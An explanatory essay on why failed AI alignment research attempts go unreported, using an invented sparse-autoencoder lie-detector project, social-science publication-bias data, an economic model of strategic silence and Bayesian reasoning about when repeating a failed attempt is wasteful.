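# Duplicated effort and repeated dead ends when alignment failures go unreported

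## What counts as an unreported alignment failure

AI alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems, including systems more capable than the present ones, behave as people intend. "Alignment failure" here means an attempt at such research that did not work, although the phrase more often refers to a model that misbehaves. Anthropic used the more common sense when it reported in August 2026 that AI agents doing alignment research had reduced ten "alignment failures". In the sense used here, the failures in such a study would be the methods that were tried and did not reduce the model's misbehavior.

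Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of the field, describes the field's aim as preventing future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. People pursue this aim in quite different settings. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ safety teams. Non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research run their own projects, as do university groups. Some people work alone on a grant or on savings. Newcomers often arrive through short programmes. AI Safety Camp (2025) ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025, and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) places fellows with experienced mentors.

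Their work ends up in equally mixed places. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) list journals, machine-learning conferences, preprint servers and online forums. They describe a gap between these venues for work that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but has little chance at a conference because, for example, it does not raise the score on an accepted benchmark. A good deal of work is never posted, even to a forum. Arb Research covers mainly papers and blog posts, and mostly leaves out what it calls "gdoc samizdat", the Google documents that researchers share with each other.

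### An invented project

Suppose a researcher, Ines, has a four-month fellowship and wants to use a chat model's internal activity, instead of its words, to detect when it is lying. She uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a neural network's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. These features are meant to be understandable to people. If one of them represents deception, a monitor could just track that feature.

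In the first month, Ines's detector catches nearly all the lies in her test set. Her mentor then asks her to compare it with a baseline, the simple existing method that a new one has to beat. The baseline here is a linear probe, a basic classifier trained directly on the network's raw activity. The probe does as well on the original test set and clearly better on kinds of lie that are new to both methods. Ines tries another layer of the network, then a larger SAE, then a combination of twenty features. These changes narrow the gap but do not close it. With three weeks left, she turns to a smaller question that she can finish, writes that up, and uses it to apply for her next post. Nobody decided to hide the detector's results, but they remain in a private code repository and a few slides from a team meeting.

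Ines has a negative result: a finding that a method did not work, that it did not beat a simple alternative, or that the evidence did not support a hypothesis. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a conference paper on negative results in machine learning, define the term more narrowly. They call a result negative when an experiment cannot reject the null hypothesis that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. They also separate new methods that fail to beat the best existing ones from established methods that turn out to be worse than people believed. They argue that papers about established methods have better standing and are published more often. Their definition fits Ines's detector, which falls in the less favoured group because it is a new method. It fits other alignment work badly because some of that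 work has no predictive score to report, as when a theorist tries and fails to prove that a certain kind of agent will accept correction.

An attempt can also fail without producing a negative result. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), a researcher describes testing a new, more efficient kind of SAE and dropping it, unconvinced that the features were good enough to justify more time. That decision was about priorities and showed little about whether the method works. Some readers objected to the word "failed", so the researcher called the next instalment *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025). "Alignment failure" is not a criticism here, and it covers inconclusive attempts as well as clearly negative ones.

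Ines may or may not have found a dead end, which is an idea that would not work even if a competent team pursued it. If she picked the wrong layer of the network, the idea failed once but could still work. The people closest to a project often cannot tell. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about, an effort to find new foundations for AI that people could align, had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory, and some of his colleagues kept trying to rescue the work.

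Ines's story draws on a real case in which the researchers did report the outcome. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful requests to a chat model. The probes were nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from the training data. Detectors built on about twenty SAE features coped with familiar data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even so, the team found it extremely hard to tell which flaws of SAEs were fundamental and which were fixable. An older case from machine learning turned out well. According to Karl and colleagues, Bengio and co-workers reported in 1994 that recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, learn poorly because the training signal fades along the way. Other researchers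 then designed a network specifically to overcome this problem.

The folder and slides that Ines left behind belong to the file drawer, the body of studies that stay unpublished because their results were negative. The term comes from psychology. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal (1979) observed that nobody can tell how many studies in a given area have been conducted but never reported. At the extreme, he wrote, journals would contain only the studies that reached statistical significance by chance, and the file drawers would contain the rest. Lishner (2021) describes the file drawer more broadly as unpublished studies. The stricter meaning is more useful here because researchers also withhold work for reasons unrelated to its results.

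Many groups in Ines's invented world, as in the real one, shared the hope behind the detector and worked on SAEs as a way to make networks readable. A research agenda is a line of work that several people or groups pursue, based on a shared idea of how to make AI safe. Arb Research treats an agenda as something that spans papers and organisations, held together by similar methods or aims, or just by the ties between leaders and collaborators. Anthropic's work on the circuits inside neural networks is a tightly organised example. The routine adjustment of models by trial and error is a much looser one, with hundreds of practitioners and no leader. In an agenda of that sort, nobody has the job of listing what its members tried and gave up.

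### Four ways a failure goes unreported

An unreported failure is a failed attempt that the next team could not find out about through a reasonable search. Such a search might include reading the relevant papers and forum posts, trying the obvious search terms and perhaps writing to one or two people. A failure that someone has written about still counts as unreported if a stranger could not find out about it this way.

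In the simplest case nobody writes anything. Ines closes the folder, and the knowledge stays with her and her mentor. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on interviews with experts in the field in 2023 and 2024, says that many ideas and opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and coworking spaces. Some of this knowledge is passed on. Before the sabbatical researcher began a project on how language models memorise facts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had told them that the problem was "cursed". A warning like that reaches only the people in the conversation, and one word cannot convey which approaches people tried or where they failed. The researcher went ahead and independently found part of the reason, which is that a small network trained on random facts exploits coincidences among them, leaving little meaning to interpret.

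Other failures get a write-up that stays inside an organisation. If Ines had worked at a company, she might have left a careful memo that only her colleagues could open. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) made most results internal by default, to be released only by explicit decision. Soares argued that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about who would read them, that explaining half-formed ideas took time, and that insights into alignment might help others build more powerful AI. The policy applied to successes as well as failures, so it did not create a file drawer in the strict sense, but it has much the same effect on an outside team looking for failed attempts. Outsiders learned from the 2020 announcement that the project had failed and that it had sought foundations for AI other than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, but not which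 constructions the staff had tried.

An organization's quality standards can keep work unpublished even without a policy of secrecy. *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects* says its writer was not ready to describe a fellowship project with Redwood Research because Redwood sets a high bar for publication. Nothing suggests that this project failed, but a high bar would presumably hold back failed projects most.

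A failure can also be public but practically impossible to find. Ines might publish her smaller question and put the lie detector in an appendix under "additional experiments". Anyone who searches for lie detection with SAEs will see a title and abstract about something else. Karl and colleagues mention an influential 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi that has a section on things that did not work, but such a section mostly helps readers who already have the paper open. Links can also fail. A commenter on *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* found that one of the project's code repositories was private. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post about publication bias in the field, opens with a line of search terms, including "negative results" and "null results", so that others looking for the topic can find it.

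Failures are hardest to recognise when researchers change their goal and publish the work as a success. Suppose Ines's detector fails on new kinds of lie, but she notices that it is good at flagging faulty examples in her dataset. She publishes a paper on cleaning data with SAEs and leaves out the lie-detection results. Every sentence in the paper may be true, but readers cannot learn from it that the detector failed at its original purpose.

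Smith and colleagues had the same opportunity. Their SAEs helped them spot misleading patterns in their training data, but they reported this as a side benefit and kept as their main finding that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes. They added that they could plausibly have found the patterns without SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did obtain similar results with simple methods on this kind of task in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Changing a goal is not improper, and the failure goes unreported only when the write-up omits the original goal. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, for example, later announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more practical problems.

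### Two harms

When a failure goes unreported, later teams may spend months on the same idea, and observers may think better of the agenda than they would if they knew. These observers include funders, managers deciding where to put staff, and students choosing a topic. MIRI described versions of both problems when it adopted its policy, though it was writing about unpublished research in general. It said that the longer a result stays internal, the more likely others are to reach it independently, "thereby wasting time on duplicated efforts". It also said that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the organisation deserved support if they could see less of its work.

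The two harms can occur separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If Ines hears that a friend is planning the same detector and sends her the slides, the friend avoids repeating the work, but a funder reviewing research on SAEs learns nothing. Donors could use MIRI's 2020 announcement to reassess the project, but a researcher with a related idea could hardly tell from it whether the staff had already tried that particular version.

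What outsiders can learn about an agenda depends heavily on the reporting rate, the share of attempts with a given outcome (success or failure) that become public. If successes and failures had the same reporting rate, outsiders would know less about the agenda, but the public results would not be biased towards success. They become biased when failures have the lower rate. Presenting a failure as a success adds to the bias, because the record loses a failure and gains a success. If Ines had published nothing, the record would have lost only the failure.

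### Repeats and duplicates

Suppose that, eleven months after Ines gives up, two graduate students in another city build the same detector. Their attempt is a sequential repeat, a later attempt at an idea that someone has already tried and abandoned. A report of Ines's attempt could have prevented theirs if the students had been able to find it and had believed it. Some sequential repeats are still worth making. The term "redundant attempt" applies only to a repeat whose expected information, training value and chance of success do not justify the time and resources it requires.

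If a university group had started on the detector in the same week as Ines, the result would have been a simultaneous duplicate, in which two or more groups try the same idea at the same time without knowing it. No report could have warned either group, because neither had a result yet, so only advance notice of their plans would have helped.

Karl and colleagues cite an example of duplicated work in mainstream machine learning, the image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG, which two teams developed independently and in parallel. They regard such duplication as a small problem when the work succeeds, since at worst it produces two rather similar papers. When both attempts fail and neither team reports it, a third team can repeat the work without knowing that it has already failed.

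Researchers sometimes do parallel work knowingly. Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. both tested SAEs against simple probes at around the same time, and both found that SAEs fell short. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda were authors on both projects, so the two groups were aware of each other.

Many real cases would fall in between. If the university group had begun a year-long project in the third month of Ines's fellowship, a report at the end of the fellowship would have come too late to stop them from starting but early enough to save them most of the year. How much work a report can save therefore depends on how much of the later attempt remains when the earlier team can report. Ideas that look obvious are especially likely to be tried more than once. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the concern of researchers "all trying the same bad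 idea first", and in a field with a steady supply of newcomers, some will start at the same time and others will arrive after the first have left.

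## How often failures go unreported, and why

Unreported failures are hard to count because they don't appear in the literature. The most reliable method is to start with a complete list of projects that people began and then find out what happened to each one. Such lists are rare, and the most informative one comes from the social sciences, so its figures apply to alignment research only by analogy.

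### Following every experiment on a list

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers submit proposals, other scholars review them, and TESS collects the data for those it accepts. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced what happened to the experiments TESS ran from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers online and wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found none. Their analysis covered 221 of the 249 experiments. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most of the hypotheses were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

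Researchers never wrote up 31 (65%) of the 48 experiments with null results, compared with only 4 of the 91 with strong results. Ten of the null results (21%) were published, compared with 62% of the strong ones. The reporting rate for null results is therefore between 21%, if only published papers count as public, and 35%, if outsiders could find every written paper. For strong results, the range is 62% to 96%. On either count, a strong result was almost three times as likely as a null one to become public.

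Journals contributed little to this gap. Among the experiments that researchers wrote up, 10 of 17 null results (59%) and 56 of 87 strong results (64%) reached publication. Most of the loss happened earlier, when researchers looked at their results and decided whether to write them up.

Weak studies do not explain the pattern either. Reviewers had approved every proposal, and TESS required samples large enough to detect an effect. Franco and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for researchers' publication records. They suspect the problem is at least as bad elsewhere in social science, because researchers who have worked to win a place in the programme have more reason than most to publish whatever they find.

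A follow-up suggests that researchers now write up more of their null results. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, and received answers about 544 of 794 proposals, including 107 that TESS had accepted. Researchers had not written up 28% of the accepted experiments with non-significant results, compared with 65% in the 2014 study. Moniz and colleagues think that the 2014 study and the wider open science movement encouraged people to write up null results. They again conclude in the 2025 version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, that the problem persists but has become substantially smaller.

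| Study and result | Experiments | Never written up | Written but not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues, null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| Franco and colleagues, mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Franco and colleagues, strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Moniz and colleagues, not significant | 46 | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| Moniz and colleagues, significant | 61 | 8% | 16% | 75% |

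The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached statistical significance, so they had no mixed category. Their non-significant results probably include some that Franco and colleagues would have called mixed, which would lower the unwritten share because authors rarely leave mixed results unwritten. Adding all the earlier mixed results to the null ones brings the unwritten share for 2002–2012 down to 41 of 130, or 32%, close to the later 28%. Adding half gives about 40%. The size of the real fall therefore depends on how people with mixed results answered the later question.

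The follow-up also covered researchers whose proposals TESS had rejected but who ran the experiment anyway, mostly on cheaper online samples. They did not write up 41% of their non-significant results. The difference from 28% could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people are quicker to drop cheaper projects. Many alignment projects are cheap, since a fellow with a laptop and some rented computing time can start one in a week.

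### Working backwards from published papers

Other researchers have tried to infer from published work what is missing. One way is to compare ordinary papers with registered reports, which some psychology journals accept. Reviewers of a registered report judge the plan before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

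Unwritten null results alone could hardly produce a gap that large. If, for illustration, 44% of psychology studies had positive results and those were three times as likely to be published as negative ones, roughly the ratio in the first TESS study, then about 70% of published papers would be positive (132 for every 56 negative ones). For 96% of published papers to be positive, positive results would have to be about thirty times as likely to be published as negative ones.

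Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions. Researchers who choose registered reports may be testing riskier ideas, in which case 44% is too low for psychology as a whole. But researchers writing ordinary papers can also make a failed study look successful, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, or by presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the data as their original one. Franco and colleagues also came across two researchers whose TESS experiments had not worked out, and who later published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller convenience samples.

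In machine learning, a weak baseline can have the same effect. Lee reports a review by McGreivy and Hakim (2024) of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to outperform standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims came from comparisons with weak baselines. That leaves about 16 articles that claimed to beat a strong baseline. Ines, the invented fellow, could have counted her lie detector as a success if her mentor had accepted a crude keyword filter as the baseline instead of a linear probe.

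McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish when machine learning performs worse than the method it is compared with. This is an inference, because they started from publications and could not count the failed attempts. Still, of all the evidence from outside alignment, theirs comes from the work most similar to alignment research. Experimenters in both fields can rerun a model with little effort, change the settings and choose the comparison after seeing the scores.

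Opinion surveys are weaker evidence. In one by a large scientific publisher, 85% of 11,069 respondents said that sharing null results was somewhat or very important. But people who already care about the subject are more likely to answer such a survey, and approving of sharing null results takes less effort than writing them up. The researchers who never wrote up their 31 TESS experiments might well have given the same answer. Respondents' reports of how they had used other people's null results are more informative. Of all respondents, 27% said they had adapted a planned study to avoid duplicating a null result, and 13% said they had cancelled a study for that reason.

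### The evidence from alignment research

There is much less evidence about alignment itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten papers for five research practices. Four dealt with training models on human feedback, three with deliberate attacks on models and other safety tests, two with the inner workings of networks, and one with robustness. Only one of the ten qualified for "reporting completeness".

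Navaie gives no separate coding rule for this marker. The closest definition is under selective reporting in the paper's scoring guide. To get full marks there, authors must report failures and null results alongside successes, give enough detail for others to challenge the results, and either fix their main outcomes in advance or explain afterwards why they chose them. If the marker follows this definition, a paper that hides no failures could still miss the standard because its authors never explained their choice of metric.

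The figure of one paper in ten also comes from a very small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Navaie did all the coding, so it is unknown whether a second coder would have agreed. Navaie calls the results indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. In a separate exercise, eight influential alignment papers all scored zero on a broader principle that combines full reporting with disclosure of funding and procedures for correcting errors. Navaie chose those papers for variety, not at random, and the coding rules require the lower score when the coder is in doubt.

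Both exercises cover only published papers, so at best they show whether authors mention what went wrong on the way to a result. They cannot show how many projects ended, like Ines's, without any paper about the original idea. Measuring that would mean listing every project that one funder or fellowship programme supported, recording the original aim of each, and checking which failures an outsider could find. Nuño Sempere's follow-up of grantees starts from such a list.

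The TESS figures are the best available guide in the meantime, but the true share for alignment could be higher or lower. Alignment researchers can post a failure on a forum the same afternoon, without having to persuade an editor. But they can also stop early more easily. A TESS experiment produces a complete dataset whatever the result, whereas Ines can abandon her detector halfway through a set of tests and never reach a result she would call final. TESS also keeps a public archive of its studies, so a later team can find even an experiment that nobody wrote up. Ines's project leaves only a private repository.

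### Why people do not write failures up

Franco and colleagues received detailed replies from 26 researchers who had obtained null results and not written them up. Fifteen said they had given up because they believed null results had no chance of publication, even when they found the results interesting. Nine had made the write-up a lower priority and moved on to other projects. The remaining two later published support for their hypotheses from smaller samples.

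The nine who moved on did so because writing up a failure can take more work than writing up a success. One working lie detector shows that SAEs can detect lies, but to persuade a sceptical reader that they can't, Ines would have to test many layers, SAE sizes and kinds of lie. With three weeks of her fellowship left, she has time either to do that or to finish the smaller question. Only the smaller question will help her find a job, while the extra tests would mostly benefit people she has never met.

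Researchers who could use a failure report also have to spend effort finding it. Lee argues that researchers had good reason to focus on sharing what worked as long as finding a relevant failure took more effort than trying again. Lee also argues that language models have made the search much easier, which would strengthen the case for publishing failures. That claim is untested, and a model cannot retrieve a result that nobody recorded.

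The fifteen researchers who expected rejection may have been too pessimistic. In the later TESS data, journals published 81% of the non-significant results that authors submitted and 82% of the significant ones. Authors probably submitted only their most interesting null results, so journals might have accepted fewer of the unwritten ones. Still, the figures suggest that some researchers hold back results that editors would accept.

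Fear of rejection by editors can explain only part of why alignment failures go unreported, because forums accept almost anything. A bigger obstacle may be that a post about a failure brings its author little reward. *Rewarding Failure*, by Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, describes the same problem among companies. Intellectual property law offers market rewards for successful research, while a failed project looks like a wasted investment even though its results could improve others' odds of success. Navaie says, without measuring either, that mainstream AI researchers nominally welcome negative results but reward them weakly. There are exceptions, such as Google DeepMind's negative result on sparse autoencoders, which mattered to a lot of people because many groups were already using them. A failed idea that nobody else has heard of has no such audience, and newcomers mostly produce failures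 of this kind.

Researchers may also worry about their reputation. Ines is about to apply for her next post, and someone who hears that her detector failed cannot tell whether the idea or Ines was at fault. The publisher's survey gives some reassurance. Of the 1,228 respondents who had recently had a paper based on null results accepted by a journal, a fifth said that publishing it had helped their reputation, and only 3% said that it had done damage. For careers, 20% reported a benefit and 6% reported harm. But the people with most to fear probably never submitted a paper, and one public failure is likely to hurt a senior scientist less than a newcomer whose only project it was.

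Even a researcher who does not mind looking unsuccessful may doubt that the failure means anything. Lee distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and ambiguous cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. Ines's detector and MIRI's failed research programme are both ambiguous. TESS researchers at least knew that their samples were large enough, but few alignment projects have that safeguard. A conscientious researcher might stay silent for fear that a premature report would put others off an idea that could still succeed.

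Researchers cannot always decide for themselves whether to report a failure. A company may have to approve anything its staff publish, and a report on a failed defence against misuse can contain details that would help an attacker. Non-profits can impose similar limits, as MIRI did. Navaie proposes four levels of release: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. The organisation would also state publicly that it had withheld something and why. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Secrecy is sometimes justified, but even then the next team has to work without knowing about the failure.

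### When a competitor gains from silence

In the economic model in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016), firms stay silent because they profit from their rivals' mistakes, whereas none of the motives above requires wanting others to fail. Two firms each choose between a safe line of research, which is known to lead somewhere, and a risky one, which may produce an innovation or turn out to be a dead end. A firm can only find out which by trying.

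Suppose firm A discovers that the risky line of research is a dead end and switches to the safe line, while firm B, unaware of this, continues with the risky one. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Akcigit and Liu. Suppose the first firm to finish the safe line wins a prize of 10. As long as B stays away, A can expect to collect all 10. If A reveals the dead end, B will switch too, each firm will have an even chance of finishing first, and A's expected prize will fall to 5. A stays silent because it would get nothing in return for that loss.

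A's silence harms society by wasting effort and delaying the safe innovation. B keeps spending money on a line of research that A already knows is a dead end, which leaves only one firm working on the safe innovation. If one firm would need 12 months on average to succeed, and success is equally likely in any month, two firms working independently would need about 6 months on average for the first success, so A's silence delays the innovation by about half a year.

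Akcigit and Liu identify a further loss, which is that firms abandon the risky line too early. This may seem odd in a model where firms also stay on it too long, but both follow from secrecy. B knows that A would hide a dead end, so it becomes suspicious when it hears nothing from A. Suppose that B, judging by its own work, gives the risky line a 60% chance of being alive. If the line is alive, there is a 50% chance that A would have announced a success by now. If it is dead, there is a 50% chance that A would have found out. When A hides dead ends, a dead line always produces silence, and B's estimate after hearing nothing falls to

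0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 43%.

If A reliably disclosed dead ends, silence would be equally likely in both cases and B's estimate would stay at 60%. A firm that gives up below 50% would therefore continue the line if dead ends were disclosed but drop it under secrecy, and some of the lines it drops would have worked.

Akcigit and Liu show that both losses are unavoidable in their model when firms act independently. They also describe a central arrangement that gives firms a reason to disclose their actions and findings promptly.

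### Whether alignment groups behave like these firms

The firms in the model care only about their own profits, but many people in alignment want the problem solved, no matter who solves it. Suppose in the example that A values each unit B gains or loses at *s* units of its own, and that B will waste effort worth 5 if nobody warns it. Silence is then worth 10 − 5*s* to A, and disclosure is worth 5 + 5*s*, so A will disclose if *s* is greater than 0.5. If writing the report also lowers A's payoff by one unit, *s* must be greater than 0.6. A shared goal helps, but even without that loss, A must care about B's success more than half as much as its own.

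That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that both firms would compete for the same fallback, which is often untrue in alignment. If Ines warns a friend off the lie detector, the friend will probably not take up the smaller question that Ines has turned to, because there are plenty of others. The effort of writing then matters more than rivalry. Ines gives up only the one unit for writing up the failure and saves her friend 5, so she will disclose if *s* is above 0.2.

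Some rivalry remains, because the two may apply for the same fellowship or grant, and a friend who has lost four months to a dead end will have less to show. This gives Ines a small selfish reason to keep quiet, although the evidence above does not show that alignment researchers act on it. The model fits AI companies better, because they compete for customers and staff, and a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Navaie argues that a laboratory that adopts strict standards of openness alone will carry the burden while competitors that do not follow gain an advantage. Navaie therefore wants publication venues, funders and regulators to require such standards of everyone.

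The number of groups also affects whether failures get reported. When there are only two firms, a firm that misleads its rival by staying silent about a failure has misled all of its competition. That advantage shrinks in a field with dozens of groups, but groups can more easily rely on each other to report. If five groups have found the same dead end, each can leave the report to the other four.

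The model also assumes that A knows the line of research is a dead end and that B cannot see A abandon it. Alignment researchers usually only suspect a dead end, and a suspicion is less useful to others than certainty but takes just as long to write down. But changes of direction are hard to hide in a small field, at least from well-connected people.

The TESS researchers' own explanations also suggest that strategic silence is not the main cause. Franco and colleagues classified replies from 26 of them, and none was recorded as wanting to keep results from competitors, although few people would admit to that in an email. If the same is true of alignment researchers outside the companies, a few paid weeks at the end of a fellowship, or some credit from the next employer, could lead them to write many of the missing reports. Companies that gain when a rival wastes months would need a stronger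 incentive, one that also makes up for the advantage they give away.

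## When repeating a failed attempt is waste

A report of a failure saves effort only if it stops an attempt that was not worth making. Whether another attempt at Ines's lie detector would waste months or be worth the risk depends on how good her attempt was, who tries next and what they would change.

### Defining a redundant attempt

A repeat is redundant if everything its team can reasonably expect from it is worth less than it costs:

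*q* × *d* × *V* + *I* + *T* < *C*

Here *q* is the probability that the idea can work, given all earlier attempts, and *d* is the chance that this team would succeed if the idea can work. *V* is the value of a success, *I* is the value of what others would learn from one more failure, *T* is the value of any training the team would not get from a different project, and *C* is the cost. Months of ordinary research are a convenient unit for *V*, *I*, *T* and *C*.

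Suppose the detector takes four months to build and a working one would be worth 60 months of ordinary research. The idea has a 20% chance of being workable, and if it is, a competent team has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 months, more than the four it takes, even without counting lessons or training.

Under this definition, whether a repeat is redundant depends on its prospects beforehand, so one that fails may still have been a good bet, and one that succeeds by luck may have been a bad one. The probability *q* also reflects every earlier attempt, including those the new team could not find out about. The two students who rebuild Ines's detector can therefore make a redundant attempt without being foolish. They think the idea has a 20% chance of working, but anyone who had seen her slides would put it lower.

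### How far a failure should lower belief

In a hypothetical set of 100 ideas like the detector, 20 can work. A competent team tries each idea once, and 10 of the workable ideas succeed. The other 10 fail, along with all 80 dead ends. Of the 90 failed ideas, 10 could still work, so the probability that an idea is workable falls from 20% to 11% after one failure. If new teams then try those 90, 5 succeed, and 5 of the remaining 85 are workable, or 6%. After a third round, the probability is 3%.

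In general, if *p* is the chance that an idea can work before anyone has tried it, the chance after *k* independent failures is

*p*(1 − *d*)^*k* / [*p*(1 − *d*)^*k* + 1 − *p*].

The numerator is the chance that the idea can work but all *k* attempts fail. The term 1 − *p* is the chance that the idea is a dead end, in which case every attempt fails.

Failures by inexperienced teams are much weaker evidence. If *d* is 0.2 instead of 0.5, belief falls only from 20% to 17% after one failure and to 14% after two. Three such failures lower it about as far as a single failure by a competent team.

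The difference can decide whether a repeat is worth making. After one competent failure, a second competent attempt is worth 0.11 × 0.5 × 60, or about 3.3 months. It takes four months, so lessons and training would have to make up the rest. After one novice failure, a competent attempt is worth 5 months, and after two, about 4.1. On these numbers, a strong team that hears of two failed fellowship projects should not dismiss the idea.

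Nobody knows *d* exactly, but readers can estimate it if a report describes how long the team worked, which variants it tried and how it chose the baseline. A report that says only "We tried this and it didn't work" doesn't give them enough detail to do that. Readers also can't account for failures they never hear about. If three competent teams have failed and only one has reported it, a reader will give the idea an 11% chance of working, when the full record would put it at 3%.

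*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) uses a more general version of the formula, in which a test can also support a false claim. Such false positives make each failure less informative. If one in five attempts at a dead end looked like a success, perhaps because the team chose a weak baseline, 16 of the 80 dead ends would not be counted as failures. The first competent failure would then lower belief to 10 in 74, or about 14%, instead of 11%.

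### Failures with a shared cause

The formula treats failures as independent: if the idea can work, one team's failure does not make another's more likely. Teams in the same field often break this assumption because they download the same SAEs, test the same model, use the same dataset and take advice from the same mentors. If the SAEs are the problem, a second team that uses them will fail too, and its failure will add little to the evidence from the first.

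Suppose that if the detector is a workable idea, there is a 62.5% chance that existing SAEs are good enough for it. With good enough SAEs, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The chance that any one attempt at a workable detector succeeds is still 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the first failure lowers the belief that the detector is workable to 11%, as before. Further failures lower that belief by different amounts in the two cases.

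| Failures so far | Independent, *d* = 0.5 | Independent, *d* = 0.2 | Same SAEs, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 11% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 9% |

However many teams fail with the same SAEs, belief in the idea never falls below about 8.6%, because the SAEs are increasingly likely to be the cause of the failures. But a fourth attempt with them would be plainly redundant, since it would have only about one chance in 1,100 of succeeding. An attempt with a new kind of SAE, whose flaws are unrelated to those of the old kind, would have a chance of about 4%, so it might not be redundant.

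*Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) describes 16 trials of steroids for patients with brain injuries, conducted over 23 years. All were too small to show whether the drugs reduced or increased deaths, and adding more small trials did not settle the question. A very large trial then showed that steroids increased deaths.

### Which failures should deter a repeat

Lee's three classes of failure help here, although Lee designed them to decide which failures are worth publishing. Type A covers flawed methods, such as too small a sample or no control for a known confounder. Type B covers sound null results, and Type C covers ambiguous cases. Lee calls the scheme preliminary and untested.

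A Type B failure should deter a repeat. If a sound experiment would detect a workable idea 80% of the time, one failure lowers belief that the idea works from 20% to about 5%. A Type A failure should deter people from repeating the mistake, but it provides little evidence against the idea. If the flaw made success impossible, *d* was zero and belief stays at 20%. Lee thinks Type A failures are worth publishing only when the error is common enough for a warning to help others.

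Type C is between the two. If the experiment was equally likely to be sound or hopelessly flawed, the average *d* is 0.4 and belief falls to 13%. Before anyone repeats the whole project, it makes sense to look for a quick test that would show which type it was. In Ines's case, that might mean spending a week checking whether her SAE has any feature that responds to the kind of lies her detector missed.

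Borji (2017), in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, similarly distinguishes a negative result from "no result", where the work is incomplete or faulty, for example because a study had too few participants or no control condition. He adds that not every negative result is interesting, and questions whether anyone should write a paper because a network failed to learn after 10 passes through the data instead of 100. Much of what alignment researchers abandon is probably closer to "no result" than to a sound null result, because people often stop as soon as they see disappointing early scores.

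The type of failure also depends on how broadly one states the claim. Ines may have shown quite soundly that one detector, built on one SAE, loses to a linear probe, but the same experiment is ambiguous evidence on whether SAEs can ever detect lies. Google DeepMind's team ran a much larger comparison and similarly could not tell which flaws of SAEs were fixable. A failure should deter people more from repeating nearly the same experiment than from trying a loosely related one, and a title such as "SAEs cannot detect lies" would deter too many people.

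### Hard cases

Replication means repeating a reported experiment to check whether its result holds. Even an identical result adds some confidence, as Borji points out, but the gain may not justify the time. Rerunning Ines's code unchanged is well worth a day or two because it could expose a bug, but rebuilding the same detector to learn the same thing isn't worth four months.

Research on eye movements offers a harder case. Greene and Wolfe reported that they could not predict what task a person was doing from where the person looked, contradicting a well-known claim by Yarbus. Borji and colleagues repeated the experiment with more data and a wider range of settings, and concluded that Yarbus had been right. Borji says that several later studies agreed. He is not a neutral judge of his own work, but repeating the experiment was reasonable whatever the result, because the earlier attempt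 had covered a limited range of settings and a wider search could find what it had missed.

Deliberate parallel attempts differ from simultaneous duplicates because the teams know about each other. Suppose two competent teams discover that they are planning the same detector, and both decide to go ahead. If they took turns, the second team could skip its attempt whenever the first succeeded, but on the illustrative numbers that happens only 10% of the time. If a second attempt would follow a failure anyway, working in parallel adds a tenth of an attempt on average and can deliver the answer four months sooner.

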